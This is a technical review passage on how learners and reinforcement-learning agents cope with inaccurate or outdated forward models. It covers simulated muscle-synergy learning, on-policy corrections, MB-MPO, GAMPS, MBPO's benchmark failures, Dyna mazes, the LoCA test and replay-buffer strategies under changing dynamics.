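Dal'Bello, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *A modular architecture for trial-by-trial learning of redundant muscle activity patterns*, tested an observed-outcome learner with wrong sensitivities, which Garibbo and colleagues had not done with their arm. They simulated a person pushing in a chosen direction while keeping the arm still. The force is f = Hm, where m lists the activity of all the muscles and the matrix H is the sensitivity. The simulated brain activates the muscles in fixed groups called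 synergies, and its forward model is Ĥ, an estimate of H.

After each attempt, the learner takes the difference between the real force and the desired one, δ = f − f*, and passes it back through Ĥ. It then changes both the synergies and the amounts in which it combines them. For a small step, the condition for this to reduce the error is

δᵀHĤᵀδ > 0

This means the change in muscle activity computed from the model must be within 90 degrees of the change computed from the true sensitivity. This condition extends to many muscles the requirement that w and ŵ have the same sign.

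Dal'Bello and colleagues applied three disturbances. One rotated the force, which here does change the sensitivity. The other two were "virtual surgeries", in which software changes the direction of the force that each muscle produces, as if a surgeon had moved the tendons. The old synergies can still produce forces in every direction after a compatible surgery, but after an incompatible one they can push only along a single line, so the person has to find new combinations of muscles. In an earlier experiment, people had learned compatible surgeries faster.

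For each disturbance, the simulation compared a forward model that never changed, one that learned gradually, and one that was correct from the start. For the rotation and the compatible surgery, this made no significant difference to the final error. The learner compensated even with a permanently wrong model. For the incompatible surgery, the results were

- with the fixed model, the error rose above its level at the start of the disturbance;
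- with the gradually learned model, the error fell slowly;
- with the correct model, it fell as fast as under the other two disturbances.

The fixed model failed because updates based on it kept increasing the muscle activity that used to correct the error. That activity no longer had the right effect, so the simulated muscles worked much harder while the force got worse. The combinations of muscle activity that would have helped had no effect on the force before the surgery, so their sensitivity in the old model was zero and the updates never increased them. A wrong model can therefore block an observed-outcome update even when none of its sensitivities has the wrong sign, if its sensitivity for a useful action is zero.

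Better predictions again did not reliably lead to better corrections. Under the incompatible surgery, the forward model's prediction error fell faster than under the other disturbances, though it soon levelled off, while the error in the force fell more slowly. The model's predictions had improved for the muscle activity the learner was already producing, but that activity contained few examples of the new muscle combinations. Random variation in the muscles helped, since learning under the incompatible surgery was slower when Dal'Bello and colleagues removed it.

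The simulation matches the human results only qualitatively, because people changed their muscle patterns more than the simulated learner did. The true relation between muscle activity and force was linear, so the forward model could in principle become exact. Dal'Bello and colleagues also did not include a predicted-outcome learner, which would have shown how much the observed error contributed to recovery from the rotation and the compatible surgery.

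## Benchmark experiments with inaccurate learned models

Researchers test most new reinforcement learning methods on simulated robots, such as a two-legged "half-cheetah" that must run forwards or a one-legged hopper. The simulation's rules stay fixed during learning, so a model is wrong only because the agent has learned it imperfectly or because the experimenters have added an error on purpose. These tasks take hundreds of steps, and most of the agents in this section practise on rollouts from a learned model, so prediction errors can compound along each rollout.

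### Predicted improvement and real improvement

When an agent improves its policy inside a model, some of the improvement may not carry over to the real system. Fröhlich, Lefarov and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, put a limit on the loss. Let J be a policy's expected total reward on the real system and Ĵ its expected total reward in the model. Then

J_new − J_old ≥ (Ĵ_new − Ĵ_old) − |J_new − Ĵ_new| − |J_old − Ĵ_old|

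The first term on the right is the improvement the model predicts. The second is the off-policy model error, which is the error in the model's reward estimate for the new policy, whose actions the agent has not yet tried. The third is the on-policy model error, the same quantity for the old policy, which collected the latest data. Suppose the model predicts a rise in reward from 100 to 120, but its estimates are off by 8 for the old policy and 15 for the new one. Under the bound, the real reward could then fall by as much as 3.

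The on-policy error is avoidable because the agent has just recorded the old policy running on the real system. Replaying those recordings instead of using a model would shrink this error to zero as more recordings accumulated. But the recordings don't include the results of actions the agent didn't take. A learned model can predict those results, though its small errors build up even when it simulates the old policy.

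Fröhlich and colleagues combine the two in a method called on-policy corrections (OPC). Suppose the agent recorded a step from state s_t to s_{t+1} under action a_t, and now wants to simulate action a in state s. OPC predicts the next state as

s_{t+1} + [f̂(s, a) − f̂(s_t, a_t)]

OPC starts from the recorded next state and uses the model f̂ only to estimate how much the new state and action change it. If the recorded next state was 5, and the model predicts 4 for the recorded action and 4.5 for the new one, OPC predicts 5 + (4.5 − 4) = 5.5.

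This is the correction of Abbeel and colleagues with its terms rearranged. Their version assumed a nearly deterministic system, used a single recorded trial and needed a line search on the real system. OPC picks a recorded trajectory at random for each simulated rollout, so the system's random disturbances come from the data, and it needs no line search. For a deterministic policy, Fröhlich and colleagues prove that the on-policy error goes to zero as recordings accumulate, however bad the model is. For a stochastic policy, their bound grows exponentially with the length of the rollout. The method also requires the agent to observe the full state, and to change its policy slowly because the recordings are only informative about similar behaviour.

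### Where a small error reverses the gradient

Fröhlich and colleagues tested how this affects the policy gradient, using the system from the earlier two-step example, s′ = s + a with the policy a = θs, for which the best parameter is θ = −1. They gave the model a sensitivity of 1 + Δ instead of the correct 1, and checked whether its gradient had the right sign for many combinations of θ and Δ. Even small errors produced the wrong sign for some policies.

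The location of these policies follows from the equations. The model's best parameter is −1/(1 + Δ), and a gradient computed entirely in the model always points towards it. The sign is therefore wrong for every θ between that value and −1. With Δ = 0.1, this is the range from −1 to about −0.91. At θ = −0.95, using the starting state of 1 and the reward function exp(−(s/0.05)²) from the paper, the gradient of the total reward is

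- −14.9 on the real system
- +17.8 in the model
- −16.2 in the model with OPC

With a better model, the gradient has the wrong sign for a narrower range of policies, but the range never disappears and always borders on the optimum, where learning is supposed to end. With OPC, the sign was correct in much more of the map. But when the model had a large error in how the state carries over from one step to the next, Fröhlich and colleagues found policies for which even the corrected gradient pointed the wrong way, as in the two-step example with Â = 1.5.

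### MuJoCo and PyBullet

For the full-scale tests, Fröhlich and colleagues built OPC into MBPO, which starts short simulated rollouts from real states. MBPO passes its simulated data to SAC (soft actor-critic), a model-free relative of DDPG that uses a stochastic policy and rewards it for keeping its actions varied. SAC improves the policy by differentiating its critic, not the forward model. OPC therefore helps by making the simulated data more realistic, whereas an observed-outcome update would use the model's derivatives directly.

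"On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning" compared OPC with plain SAC and with the paper's own variant of MBPO on four walking and running tasks, each run in two physics simulators, MuJoCo and PyBullet. With ten runs per method, OPC and the MBPO variant differed only marginally on MuJoCo. On PyBullet, the MBPO variant learned little or nothing, while OPC found good policies after relatively few real steps. One difference between the two versions of the tasks is that the PyBullet robots start from a much wider range of positions.

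The MBPO variant that failed on PyBullet trained its policy without any real transitions, whereas the original mixes in about 5%. Fröhlich and colleagues also ran the original code, but only on MuJoCo tasks. In those tests, the share of real data mattered a great deal on the hopper, and SAC learned more slowly than the model-based methods on the hopper and half-cheetah. A small amount of real data might have prevented MBPO's failure on PyBullet too.

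The problem is easier to see in CartPole, a simpler task in which a cart must balance a pole. The MBPO variant learned the task when the state contained the pole's angle, but failed when the state contained the angle's sine and cosine instead, although the physics was identical. When Fröhlich and colleagues simulated a perfect balancing policy for 20 steps in the learned model, many rollouts drifted to cosines greater than 1, which is impossible. With OPC, the simulated cosines stayed close to 1, and the agent learned the task with either description of the state.

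### How a policy exploits its model

In these examples, the problem comes only from the model's errors. Policy improvement can add to the problem because it searches for behaviour that scores well in the model, and so favours behaviour the model overrates as well as behaviour that is good.

If 100 policies are equally good and the model's estimates of their rewards have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the policy with the best estimate will look about 2.5 better than it is, even though the estimates are right on average. Searching more policies increases this overestimate because it finds larger errors. Clavera, Rothfuss and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization*, describe the results as ranging from mediocre behaviour to catastrophic failure.

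A common defence against model error is an ensemble, a set of models that start from different random weights and train on different subsets of the data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere. Averaging five models reduces the overestimate in the example from 2.5 to about 1.1 if their errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it if they all make the same error.

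An agent can also use the disagreement between models by subtracting a penalty from the predicted reward. For example, if one action has a predicted reward of 10 and a disagreement of 4, and another has a predicted reward of 8 and a disagreement of 1, subtracting the disagreement gives scores of 6 and 7, so the agent prefers the second action. Other methods discard simulated transitions on which the models are too uncertain. Both approaches make the agent more cautious. Clavera and colleagues note that policies trained to do well under every plausible model tend to be too conservative, since the agent can't tell a good action in a little-known region from a dangerous one.

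Their own method, MB-MPO, uses the ensemble differently. It looks for a policy that can adapt quickly to any of the models, which is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Each round has four steps:

- the agent simulates rollouts of its policy in each model separately;
- for each model, it takes one policy gradient step, which gives a slightly different adapted policy per model;
- it changes the original policy so that the adapted policies do better on average in their own models;
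- it runs the adapted policies on the real system and retrains the models on the results.

In the last step, the real trials supply data where each model is wrong, because each adapted policy tends to exploit the errors of its own model. Collecting data with the adapted policies instead of the original policy improved performance by 12% on the half-cheetah and 11% on a two-legged walker.

MB-MPO matched the final performance of four model-free methods, including DDPG, on six simulated tasks while using 10 to 100 times less real data. An imperfect model therefore does not necessarily lower final performance. The tasks were fairly short, at 200 steps, and the model-free methods were those available in 2018.

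### Planted bias on the half-cheetah

Clavera and colleagues then deliberately made the models worse by adding noise to every predicted state on the half-cheetah task. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and a nonzero mean, or bias. In every round they drew a new bias for each of the five models, uniformly between zero and a chosen maximum. They compared their method with ME-TRPO, which trains one policy on rollouts from the whole ensemble without adapting it to each model.

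With a maximum bias of 0.5 or 1.0, ME-TRPO failed catastrophically. MB-MPO did better at every bias level and still learned to run forwards at the highest, though less well than with models without added bias. Because all the biases were positive, they averaged about half the maximum across the five models. Disagreement among the models could reveal how the biases varied around that average, but not the average itself.

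The test shows that two methods with equally bad models can perform very differently. It included no model-free method, but the planted bias could not have affected one, since it would have learned only from the unchanged simulator. ME-TRPO at a bias of 1.0 would presumably have performed worse than any model-free method that could learn the task.

Planted errors are convenient because the experimenter knows their size and cause, but they poorly represent the errors a model develops on its own. A planted bias is equally large in every state, whereas natural errors are largest where data are scarce, and policy improvement can lead the agent into those states. Clavera and colleagues also drew new biases every round, so no policy could keep exploiting the same error, whereas a natural error can persist for as long as the agent avoids the data that would correct it. Finally, adding a constant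 to a prediction does not change the model's one-step sensitivity, as in the example of the arm with an offset model, but a badly fitted network can get that sensitivity wrong too.

Clavera and colleagues ran a second test without planted errors, lengthening the half-cheetah task to 1,000 steps so that natural errors had more time to build up. With adaptation, all three runs converged steadily to the best performance. Without it, one run learned properly, another got stuck, and another lost good behaviour it had already learned. Three runs are few, but the results favour adaptation, as they did in the test with planted errors.

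### Better predictions without better control

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether an agent earns more reward when it plans with a more accurate model. They compared the accuracy of 1,000 models of a cart and pole, and 2,400 of a half-cheetah, with the rewards that an agent earned using them. They measured accuracy by likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the transitions that occurred.

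Models that were more accurate on data from expert behaviour tended to lead to higher reward, with many exceptions. Accuracy on data that covered the whole range of states and actions had no clear relation to reward. Accuracy and reward also diverged during training on the cart-pole task, where the reward rose and then fell while the error on held-out data was still slowly decreasing.

They also searched for small changes to one cart-pole model that would reduce the reward without reducing the model's likelihood. Changing only the last layer, about 1% of the network's parameters, cut the reward from 176 to 98 and slightly improved the likelihood. This proves that an accurate model can be bad for planning, but the search was designed to find such a model, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training often produces one. The agent in these experiments also used planning, so the results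 are not direct evidence about policy gradients.

The mismatch arises because likelihood weights every recorded transition equally, while control depends mostly on a few. Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to transitions near an expert's path, and the agent then learned the cart-pole task from less data. This has little practical use, since an agent that already knew the expert's path would have little need to learn. A survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collects many later remedies. The mismatch may matter less in a fixed environment than in a changing one. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that fitting a model only to the current policy's data is acceptable as long as the task stays the same.

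### Training the model for the policy gradient

*Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search* (D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues, 2019) works out where a model needs to be accurate when it cannot be accurate everywhere. The goal is to estimate the policy gradient accurately from a fixed set of recorded trajectories.

GAMPS uses the learned model only to estimate how good actions are. Like REINFORCE, it takes real states and actions and makes the better actions more likely. REINFORCE scores an action by the total reward of the recorded trajectory that contains it, whereas GAMPS uses the average reward over many simulated rollouts that start with that action. Model errors can distort these simulated rewards, but GAMPS scores actions only at real states and never differentiates the model.

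D'Oro and colleagues bound the resulting error in the gradient, and the bound shows which transitions matter. They then train the model by maximizing a weighted likelihood, in which the transition at step t has the weight

w_t = γᵗ · ρ_t · (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_t)

Here γ is the discount factor. The ratio ρ_t is the probability of the recorded actions up to step t under the current policy, divided by their probability under the policy that collected the data, so action sequences that the current policy is much less likely to produce get little weight. The length of the derivative of log π is g, which is zero when changing the policy's parameters cannot alter the probability of the chosen action.

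Because of the sum over g, a transition matters only if it follows a choice that the agent could still change. For example, if g is 0, 2 and 1 over three steps, the discount factor is 0.9, and ρ is always 1, then the weights are 0, 1.8 and 2.43. The model can be completely wrong about the first step, because the agent will act the same way there whatever it learns.

D'Oro and colleagues built a 5-by-5 grid with two areas, where the same action moves the agent in a different direction in each. They restricted the model to predicting the movement from the action alone, without the agent's position, so it could not fit both areas. The policy was fixed in one area, so the agent could improve its behaviour only in the other.

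| | Ordinary likelihood | GAMPS weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of next states predicted correctly | 0.765 | 0.357 |
| Mean squared error of the estimated action values | 11.8 | 633.8 |
| Cosine of the angle to the true gradient | 0.449 | 1.000 |

The GAMPS model was much worse than the ordinary model by every usual standard. It was wrong about nearly two thirds of all transitions, and its estimates of future reward were far off. Yet its gradient pointed in exactly the right direction, because the model was accurate in the one area where the policy could change. The ordinary model's gradient was about 63 degrees off. This is within the 90-degree limit, so small steps would still raise the reward, but inefficiently.

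D'Oro and colleagues designed the grid to make this point, but few real tasks divide so neatly, so they added two continuous tasks. In a minigolf game, the ball rolls over two surfaces with different friction, and the model is too simple to represent both. In the other task, a three-link robot swims, and the model is a small neural network. On all three tasks, GAMPS outperformed the same approach with an ordinary model, REINFORCE, and a less noisy variant of REINFORCE that credits each action only with later rewards. All the methods performed poorly on the grid when they had only ten recorded trajectories.

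All the methods, including REINFORCE, had to learn from trajectories recorded under a different policy. REINFORCE therefore could not use fresh rewards, which is its main strength. With such data, it must reweight whole trajectories by how likely they are under its current policy, and the weights become extremely uneven as that policy moves away from the one that collected the data. The results show that a limited model can make better use of a fixed data set, but not that GAMPS would outperform REINFORCE if REINFORCE could run new trials.

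### Natural errors that stop learning altogether

MBPO's reputation comes largely from its results on OpenAI Gym, a collection of tasks that includes the MuJoCo hopper and half-cheetah. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) repeated the comparison with SAC on six Gym tasks and extended it to 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and the same physics engine. MBPO matched or beat SAC on the Gym tasks but generally did worse than SAC on the Control Suite, where it never improved on a random policy in six of the tasks.

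Without its simulated data, MBPO is SAC, which learned the six tasks well, so the simulated data must have caused MBPO's failures. ALM, a model-based method built on DDPG, failed on the same six tasks and also learned well without its simulated data. Compounding errors can't explain MBPO's failures, because Barkley and Fridovich-Keil used single-step simulated rollouts.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured the learned models' prediction error as a percentage of the true value's magnitude, using transitions from the agent's replay buffer. The error fell well below 25% on all six Gym tasks, but stayed above 25% on the six tasks where MBPO failed and above 100% on the hopper tasks. When they replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no errors, MBPO still failed to learn faster than SAC on four of six tasks. The perfect model did let MBPO learn something on tasks where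 it had learned nothing, so model error was only part of the problem.

In a follow-up study, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) trace much of the failure to two ordinary design choices. On a task in which a humanoid must stand up, MBPO's model predicted rewards near zero even for transitions with clearly positive rewards. The same network predicts the next state and the reward, and training minimizes their combined error. If a state variable typically changes by 10 and the reward is about 0.5, a 10% error in the state change adds 400 times as much to a squared-error loss as a 10% error in the reward. Training therefore does little to correct errors in the predicted reward.

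MBPO's critic takes 95% of its training data from the model. If the true reward is 0.8 and the model always predicts zero, the average reward in the critic's training data is 0.04. The critic then assigns little value to any action, so the policy stops improving and the agent doesn't collect the better data needed to correct the model. SAC avoids this problem because its critic trains only on real rewards.

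The second choice was to predict the change in the state instead of the next state. This is standard practice and usually helps, but on the humanoid it made the model's predictions much more uncertain. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil put the rewards and states on a common scale and made the model predict the next state directly. Neither change was enough alone, but together they let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks that the follow-up counts as complete failures, without spoiling its results on Gym.

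The two remaining tasks were standing and hopping with a hopper robot. Their observations include a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, and the model's Gaussian predictions fit such jumps badly. Removing the sensor let the repaired method match SAC at standing but not at hopping.

This study also tests defences against model exploitation on errors that nobody introduced deliberately. M2AC discards uncertain simulated transitions and penalizes the rewards of others, while MACURA rejects transitions whose uncertainty exceeds an adaptive threshold. On the standing humanoid, both performed no better than a random policy until Barkley and Fridovich-Keil repaired the underlying model. A likely reason is that all the models in the ensemble had learned from the same badly scaled targets. They would then agree on the wrong reward, and both methods would treat that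 agreement as low uncertainty. Clavera and colleagues had added biases that differed from model to model, which are easier for an ensemble to handle.

Fröhlich and colleagues attributed the failures on PyBullet to inaccurate rollouts, but scaling problems might also have contributed. Neither group tried the other's fix on its own tasks, so the two explanations have not been tested against each other.

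### Current world-model agents

MBPO dates from 2019, and newer agents use models differently. DreamerV3, a later version of the Dreamer agent, was not part of these experiments, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil describe it as the state of the art in learning from little data on the Control Suite, the benchmark where MBPO failed. Learning from simulated experience can therefore work on these tasks, and the failures of MBPO and ALM reflect how those methods build and use their models more than a problem with the general approach.

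Model-based agents have had mixed results against the best model-free agents. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil cite a 2025 comparison by Fujimoto and colleagues in which MR.Q, a model-free agent, was the strongest overall on continuous control, though it lost to an older model-free agent, TD7, on Gym. DreamerV3 beat MR.Q on Atari video games, but only with a network 40 times larger, and it did less well elsewhere. Model-free methods can be fragile too. CrossQ, a relative of SAC, was unreliable on the Control Suite until Palenicek and colleagues added weight normalization, which controls the size of the network's weights.

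These rankings compare complete agents that differ in network size, exploration and many other details. Nobody varied the accuracy of DreamerV3's model while holding the rest constant, so we cannot tell from the rankings how much of any performance gap comes from model error.

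## Experiments in which the environment changes during learning

In these experiments, an agent first learns a model that fits its environment, and then the experimenters change the environment so that the model no longer fits. The benchmarks in the previous section kept the environment's rules fixed. How fast the agent recovers depends on whether its behaviour leads it to encounter the change, and on how it uses the data it recorded before the change.

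### A blocked path and a new shortcut

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested Dyna agents in small grid mazes. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and then started again. Its model was a table that listed, for each square and direction, where the agent had ended up and what reward it had received. The agents took ten simulated steps after every real step.

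In the first experiment, a short path led to the goal. After 1,000 steps, Sutton blocked it and opened a longer one. The Dyna-Q agent, which estimates the value of every action in every square, kept heading for the old gap because its model still predicted a way through. Each collision with the new barrier corrected an entry in the table, and the simulated steps then lowered the value estimates back along the route. Over 50 runs, the agent reliably found the new path about 800 steps after the change. When a model overrates an action, the agent tries that action and collects the data that correct the model.

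The second experiment improved the maze. Only a long path was open for the first 3,000 steps, then a shortcut opened as well. Dyna-Q never used it, because its model still contained a barrier there and further planning kept producing the long path. Occasional random actions help little, because the agent would have to take many of them in a row to find the shortcut. Suppose an agent moves at random one time in ten and has four directions to choose from. It takes any particular unfavoured direction with a probability of 0.025, so the chance of five such moves in a row is about one in 100 million.

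An agent called Dyna-Q+ did find the shortcut. When it updates the value of an action, it replaces the reward r with

r + κ√n

where n is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that square, and κ is a small constant. With κ = 0.001, the bonus is 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.1 after 10,000. Planning spreads the bonus backwards like any other reward, so the agent may cross the whole maze to test one neglected action. These tests cost Dyna-Q+ a little reward during the first 3,000 steps, and in a maze that never changes it would eventually do worse than Dyna-Q.

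A third agent, Dyna-AHC, also learned a model but kept its policy separate from its value estimates. It earned almost no reward after the short path closed. One likely reason is that it simulates the actions its policy already prefers, so its planning can fail to use corrections to the model. Dyna-Q picks simulated actions at random, so it also evaluates the alternatives.

The changing-maze experiments included no model-free agent, so they don't show whether a model speeds up recovery. A model-free learner would probably miss the shortcut too, since nothing it experiences on the long path depends on the shortcut. Similarly, *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) points out that a component of a machine can change without altering the machine's behaviour under its current policy. The agent can then detect the change only by deliberately trying something else.

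### Learning about a change from one place

In the mazes, the agent could revisit every square after the change, so it could recover by relearning everything, with or without a model. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that rules out this kind of recovery. LoCA stands for local change adaptation. The environment has two places where an episode can end, T1 and T2, and the experiment has three phases.

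- In phase 1, T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent trains from starting points all over the environment and learns to go to T1 from almost everywhere.
- In phase 2, T1 pays only 1. The agent starts every episode close to T1, behind a one-way passage, so it experiences the lower reward but can't return to the rest of the environment.
- In phase 3, the agent can start far from T1 again, and the researchers measure how long it takes to learn to go to T2.

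An agent with a good model and thorough planning can work out during phase 2 that T2 is now the better destination, although it hasn't been near T2 since the change. A model-free agent mostly lowers its value estimates for the states it visits, and has to relearn its estimates for the other states in phase 3.

The LoCA regret measures the training steps lost in phase 3. Training pauses at regular intervals for a test, which records the share f of episodes in which the agent reaches T2 in time. Each interval adds its length times 1 − f to the regret. An agent that always fails for 10,000 steps and always succeeds afterwards has a regret of 10,000.

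van Seijen and colleagues ran model-free and model-based agents on the same tasks. The model-free agents were Q-learning and Sarsa, which estimate action values from real steps. The version of Sarsa they used also passes each reward back to earlier actions. One task was a grid of 25 by 4 squares. The other was Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill.

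| Task | Agent | Steps lost after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Q-learning (model-free) | 39,520 |
| Grid | Sarsa (model-free) | 14,920 |
| Grid | One-step model, planning over all states | 0 |
| Grid | One-step model, planning only for the current state | 1,720 |
| Grid | Two-step model | 24,870 |
| Grid | Five-step model | 34,770 |
| Mountain Car | Sarsa (model-free) | 7,300 |
| Mountain Car | MuZero, best of six settings | 2,240 |
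| Mountain Car | MuZero, worst of six settings | 6,120 |

The one-step model with full planning lost no steps, even when the researchers slowed its learning tenfold in the earlier phases. But the two-step and five-step models did worse than Sarsa. A two-step model predicts where the agent will be two steps after an action, and the second step depends on the policy. After phase 1, its predictions therefore reflect a policy of heading to T1, and phase 2 provides no data to correct them for states the agent doesn't visit in that phase.

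MuZero, a DeepMind agent that searches through possible action sequences in a learned model, lost less than a third as many steps as Sarsa after the change when using its best setting. When both started untrained, MuZero with the same setting lost more steps than Sarsa (15,210 versus 12,550), so its advantage came from something it had learned in phase 1, not from faster learning in general. A perfect planner would still have done better, losing no steps. Another model-based agent, PlaNet, never learned Mountain Car well enough for the test to apply.

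These are the clearest recovery times for the two kinds of learning on the same tasks, but the test favors model-based agents because only a reward changed, so everything the agents had learned about movement remained correct. The comparison does not show what happens when the dynamics change and the learned model becomes outdated.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They measured reward during phase 2 itself, from starting points throughout the environment, and called an agent adaptive if it came close to the best possible reward in both phase 1 and phase 2.

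On a grid with some random movement, an agent with a one-step model adapted when it planned over randomly chosen states, but not when it planned over only the current state. An agent with a two-step model also failed to adapt. These two agents earned less than Sarsa, which had not adapted either, because they mostly moved back and forth and reached neither goal, while Sarsa still went to T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1. Partly corrected values can therefore produce worse behaviour than uncorrected ones.

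Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, the second version of Dreamer, on a simulated two-jointed arm with two targets. Both agents learn from images. Both learned the task in phase 1 and failed to adapt in phase 2. The tests pointed to four causes of failure, some of them in the simpler agents:

- planning updates values only where the agent currently is, which may also explain part of MuZero's result;
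- the model predicts several steps ahead and so assumes the old policy;
- a large replay buffer keeps supplying rewards from before the change;
- a small replay buffer soon contains nothing from the places the agent no longer visits, and a neural network's predictions for those places deteriorate.

### Old data against forgetting

The last two causes pull in opposite directions. A model that learns the reward at T1 by minimizing squared error predicts the average of the T1 rewards in the buffer. If half of the recorded visits to T1 are old, it predicts 2.5, which is still more than the 2 available at T2, so the agent keeps going to T1. Ignoring differences in distance, new visits must make up more than two thirds of the recorded visits to T1 before the agent switches to T2. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2023) found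 that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted about 2.5 at the end of phase 2.

With a small buffer, DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1 but no longer predicted the reward at T2. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, occurs because a neural network uses the same weights for all its predictions, so training on one region alters its predictions for others unless the training data also include them. Wan and colleagues tried emptying the buffers at the start of each phase to remove old data and refilling them with 50 episodes of random behaviour, but the agents still failed phase 2.

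One solution is to limit how much the parts of the network share. Wan and colleagues built a version of Dyna with a linear model whose inputs each respond to a small region of the state space. It learned from each new step without a replay buffer, and in phase 2 of a Mountain Car task it came close to the best possible reward, while Sarsa failed. A version with neural networks and a replay buffer didn't adapt at any buffer size they tried.

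Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the neural networks and changed the rule for deleting data. An ordinary buffer removes the oldest entry of all. Their local-forgetting buffer removes the oldest entry from the same neighbourhood as the new one. It works as follows:

- Before the main training, the agent moves at random and learns a map of the states in which states one action apart lie close together and others lie further apart.
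- When a new transition arrives, the agent looks for stored transitions whose starting states are within a fixed distance on this map.
- If that neighbourhood is already full, the agent deletes its oldest entry and stores the new one.

In phase 2, new experience near T1 therefore replaces old experience there, while data from the rest of the environment stay in the buffer. With this rule, the neural-network version of Dyna adapted on Mountain Car and on a small grid shown as images. On Mountain Car it needed about 30,000 stored transitions, while the best ordinary buffer failed even with 4.5 million. PlaNet and DreamerV2 also adapted on the arm task.

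On the grid, agents with the largest ordinary buffers behaved nearly optimally for a short time in phase 2 before their performance fell again. During that time, the buffers contained enough new data to correct the reward at T1 and enough old data to preserve the rest. An agent with an ordinary buffer may therefore seem to have adapted if the experiment ends during this period.

All these tests changed only the reward, so they leave open whether local forgetting works when the dynamics are stale. If movement itself changes, states that used to be one step apart may no longer be, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that the map would then need updating. Their version for PlaNet and DreamerV2 removes only old rewards from training and keeps the old movements. If a motor weakens, the dynamics change everywhere at once, so the data from places the agent hasn't revisited are wrong too. *Partial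 Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes a harder LoCA test in which the transitions change and the rewards are random.

The best training data also differ between fixed and changing tasks. *Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2023) found that, even in an unchanging environment, a model trained equally on data from all past policies predicts less well for the current policy. Giving more weight to data from policies similar to it improved learning. But a model that is accurate only around current behaviour fails the LoCA test, where the best route after the change runs through places the agent has stopped visiting.

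### World models under changed dynamics

Experiments from 2026 change the dynamics themselves, and they show that old data can prevent recovery when a change is large and lasting. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, then either doubled gravity or halved the strength of the motors. From the same trained agent, Yang compared three responses:

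- continue training and keep all the data;
- replace the part of the network that predicts the dynamics with a fresh one;
- keep the network and reduce the buffer from about 150,000 transitions to the latest 10,000, so that new data soon push out everything older.

| Change | Response | Mean return, first 30,000 frames | Mean return, next 60,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | Keep all data | 268 | 256 |
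| Gravity doubled | Fresh dynamics model | 171 | 441 |
| Gravity doubled | Discard old data | 323 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | Keep all data | 172 | 173 |
| Motor strength halved | Fresh dynamics model | 183 | 440 |
| Motor strength halved | Discard old data | 278 | 467 |

The agents that kept all their data and those that discarded the old data started with identical networks and learned in the same way, so the difference between them comes from the old data, not from a general inability of the network to learn again. Training a fresh dynamics model eventually worked almost as well as discarding the old data, but it took longer because the model had to relearn what had not changed.

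The experiment stopped 90,000 frames after the change, when the full buffer still contained many old transitions, so the agents that kept them might have recovered later. Even the best response averaged only about half the agent's return before the change, which was roughly 900. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since a robot may not be able to walk as well under double gravity, and Yang doesn't report the best achievable return. The three runs for each response also started from the same trained agent, so they are weak evidence of how much the result depends on the initial training.

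Discarding old data was the wrong response to a milder change. When gravity rose by only half, the agent that kept everything returned to about 900, while the one that discarded old data levelled off at about 716. Much of the old experience was still nearly right, so losing it did more harm than its errors did. Whether the change lasts also matters. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the same change can favour discarding data if it lasts and keeping data if it recurs. For example, a robot that picks up and puts down the same load all day will need its old data again within minutes.

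**Gradual change.** A motor that wears out offers no single moment at which to discard data. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, analysed this case using Gaussian processes, a type of model that also estimates its own uncertainty. With probability close to one, the model's error at any state and action is at most

βσ + ξ · (total change in the dynamics over the period the data cover)

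Here σ is the model's estimate of its uncertainty, and β and ξ are factors that depend on the amount of data and the type of model. If the system never changes, the second term is zero and σ indicates the error fairly well. But σ depends only on which states and actions are in the data, not on the outcomes recorded. After ten thousand old trials of an action, σ is small for that action even if the motor has since lost half its strength.

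A change in the environment weakens defences against model error that rely on uncertainty, because the models in an ensemble can all make the same outdated prediction if they were trained on the same old data.

The analysis of Iten and colleagues also shows how much data to keep. Suppose an agent empties its buffer every H episodes. Leaving out factors that usually grow slowly, their bound on the total reward lost over N episodes is proportional to

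N/√H + H^(3/2) · P

where P is the total amount of change in the dynamics. The first term is the cost of having too little data, and the second is the cost of old data. Setting the derivative with respect to H to zero gives a best H proportional to √(N/P). If the system changes four times as much over the same period, the agent should empty its buffer twice as often.

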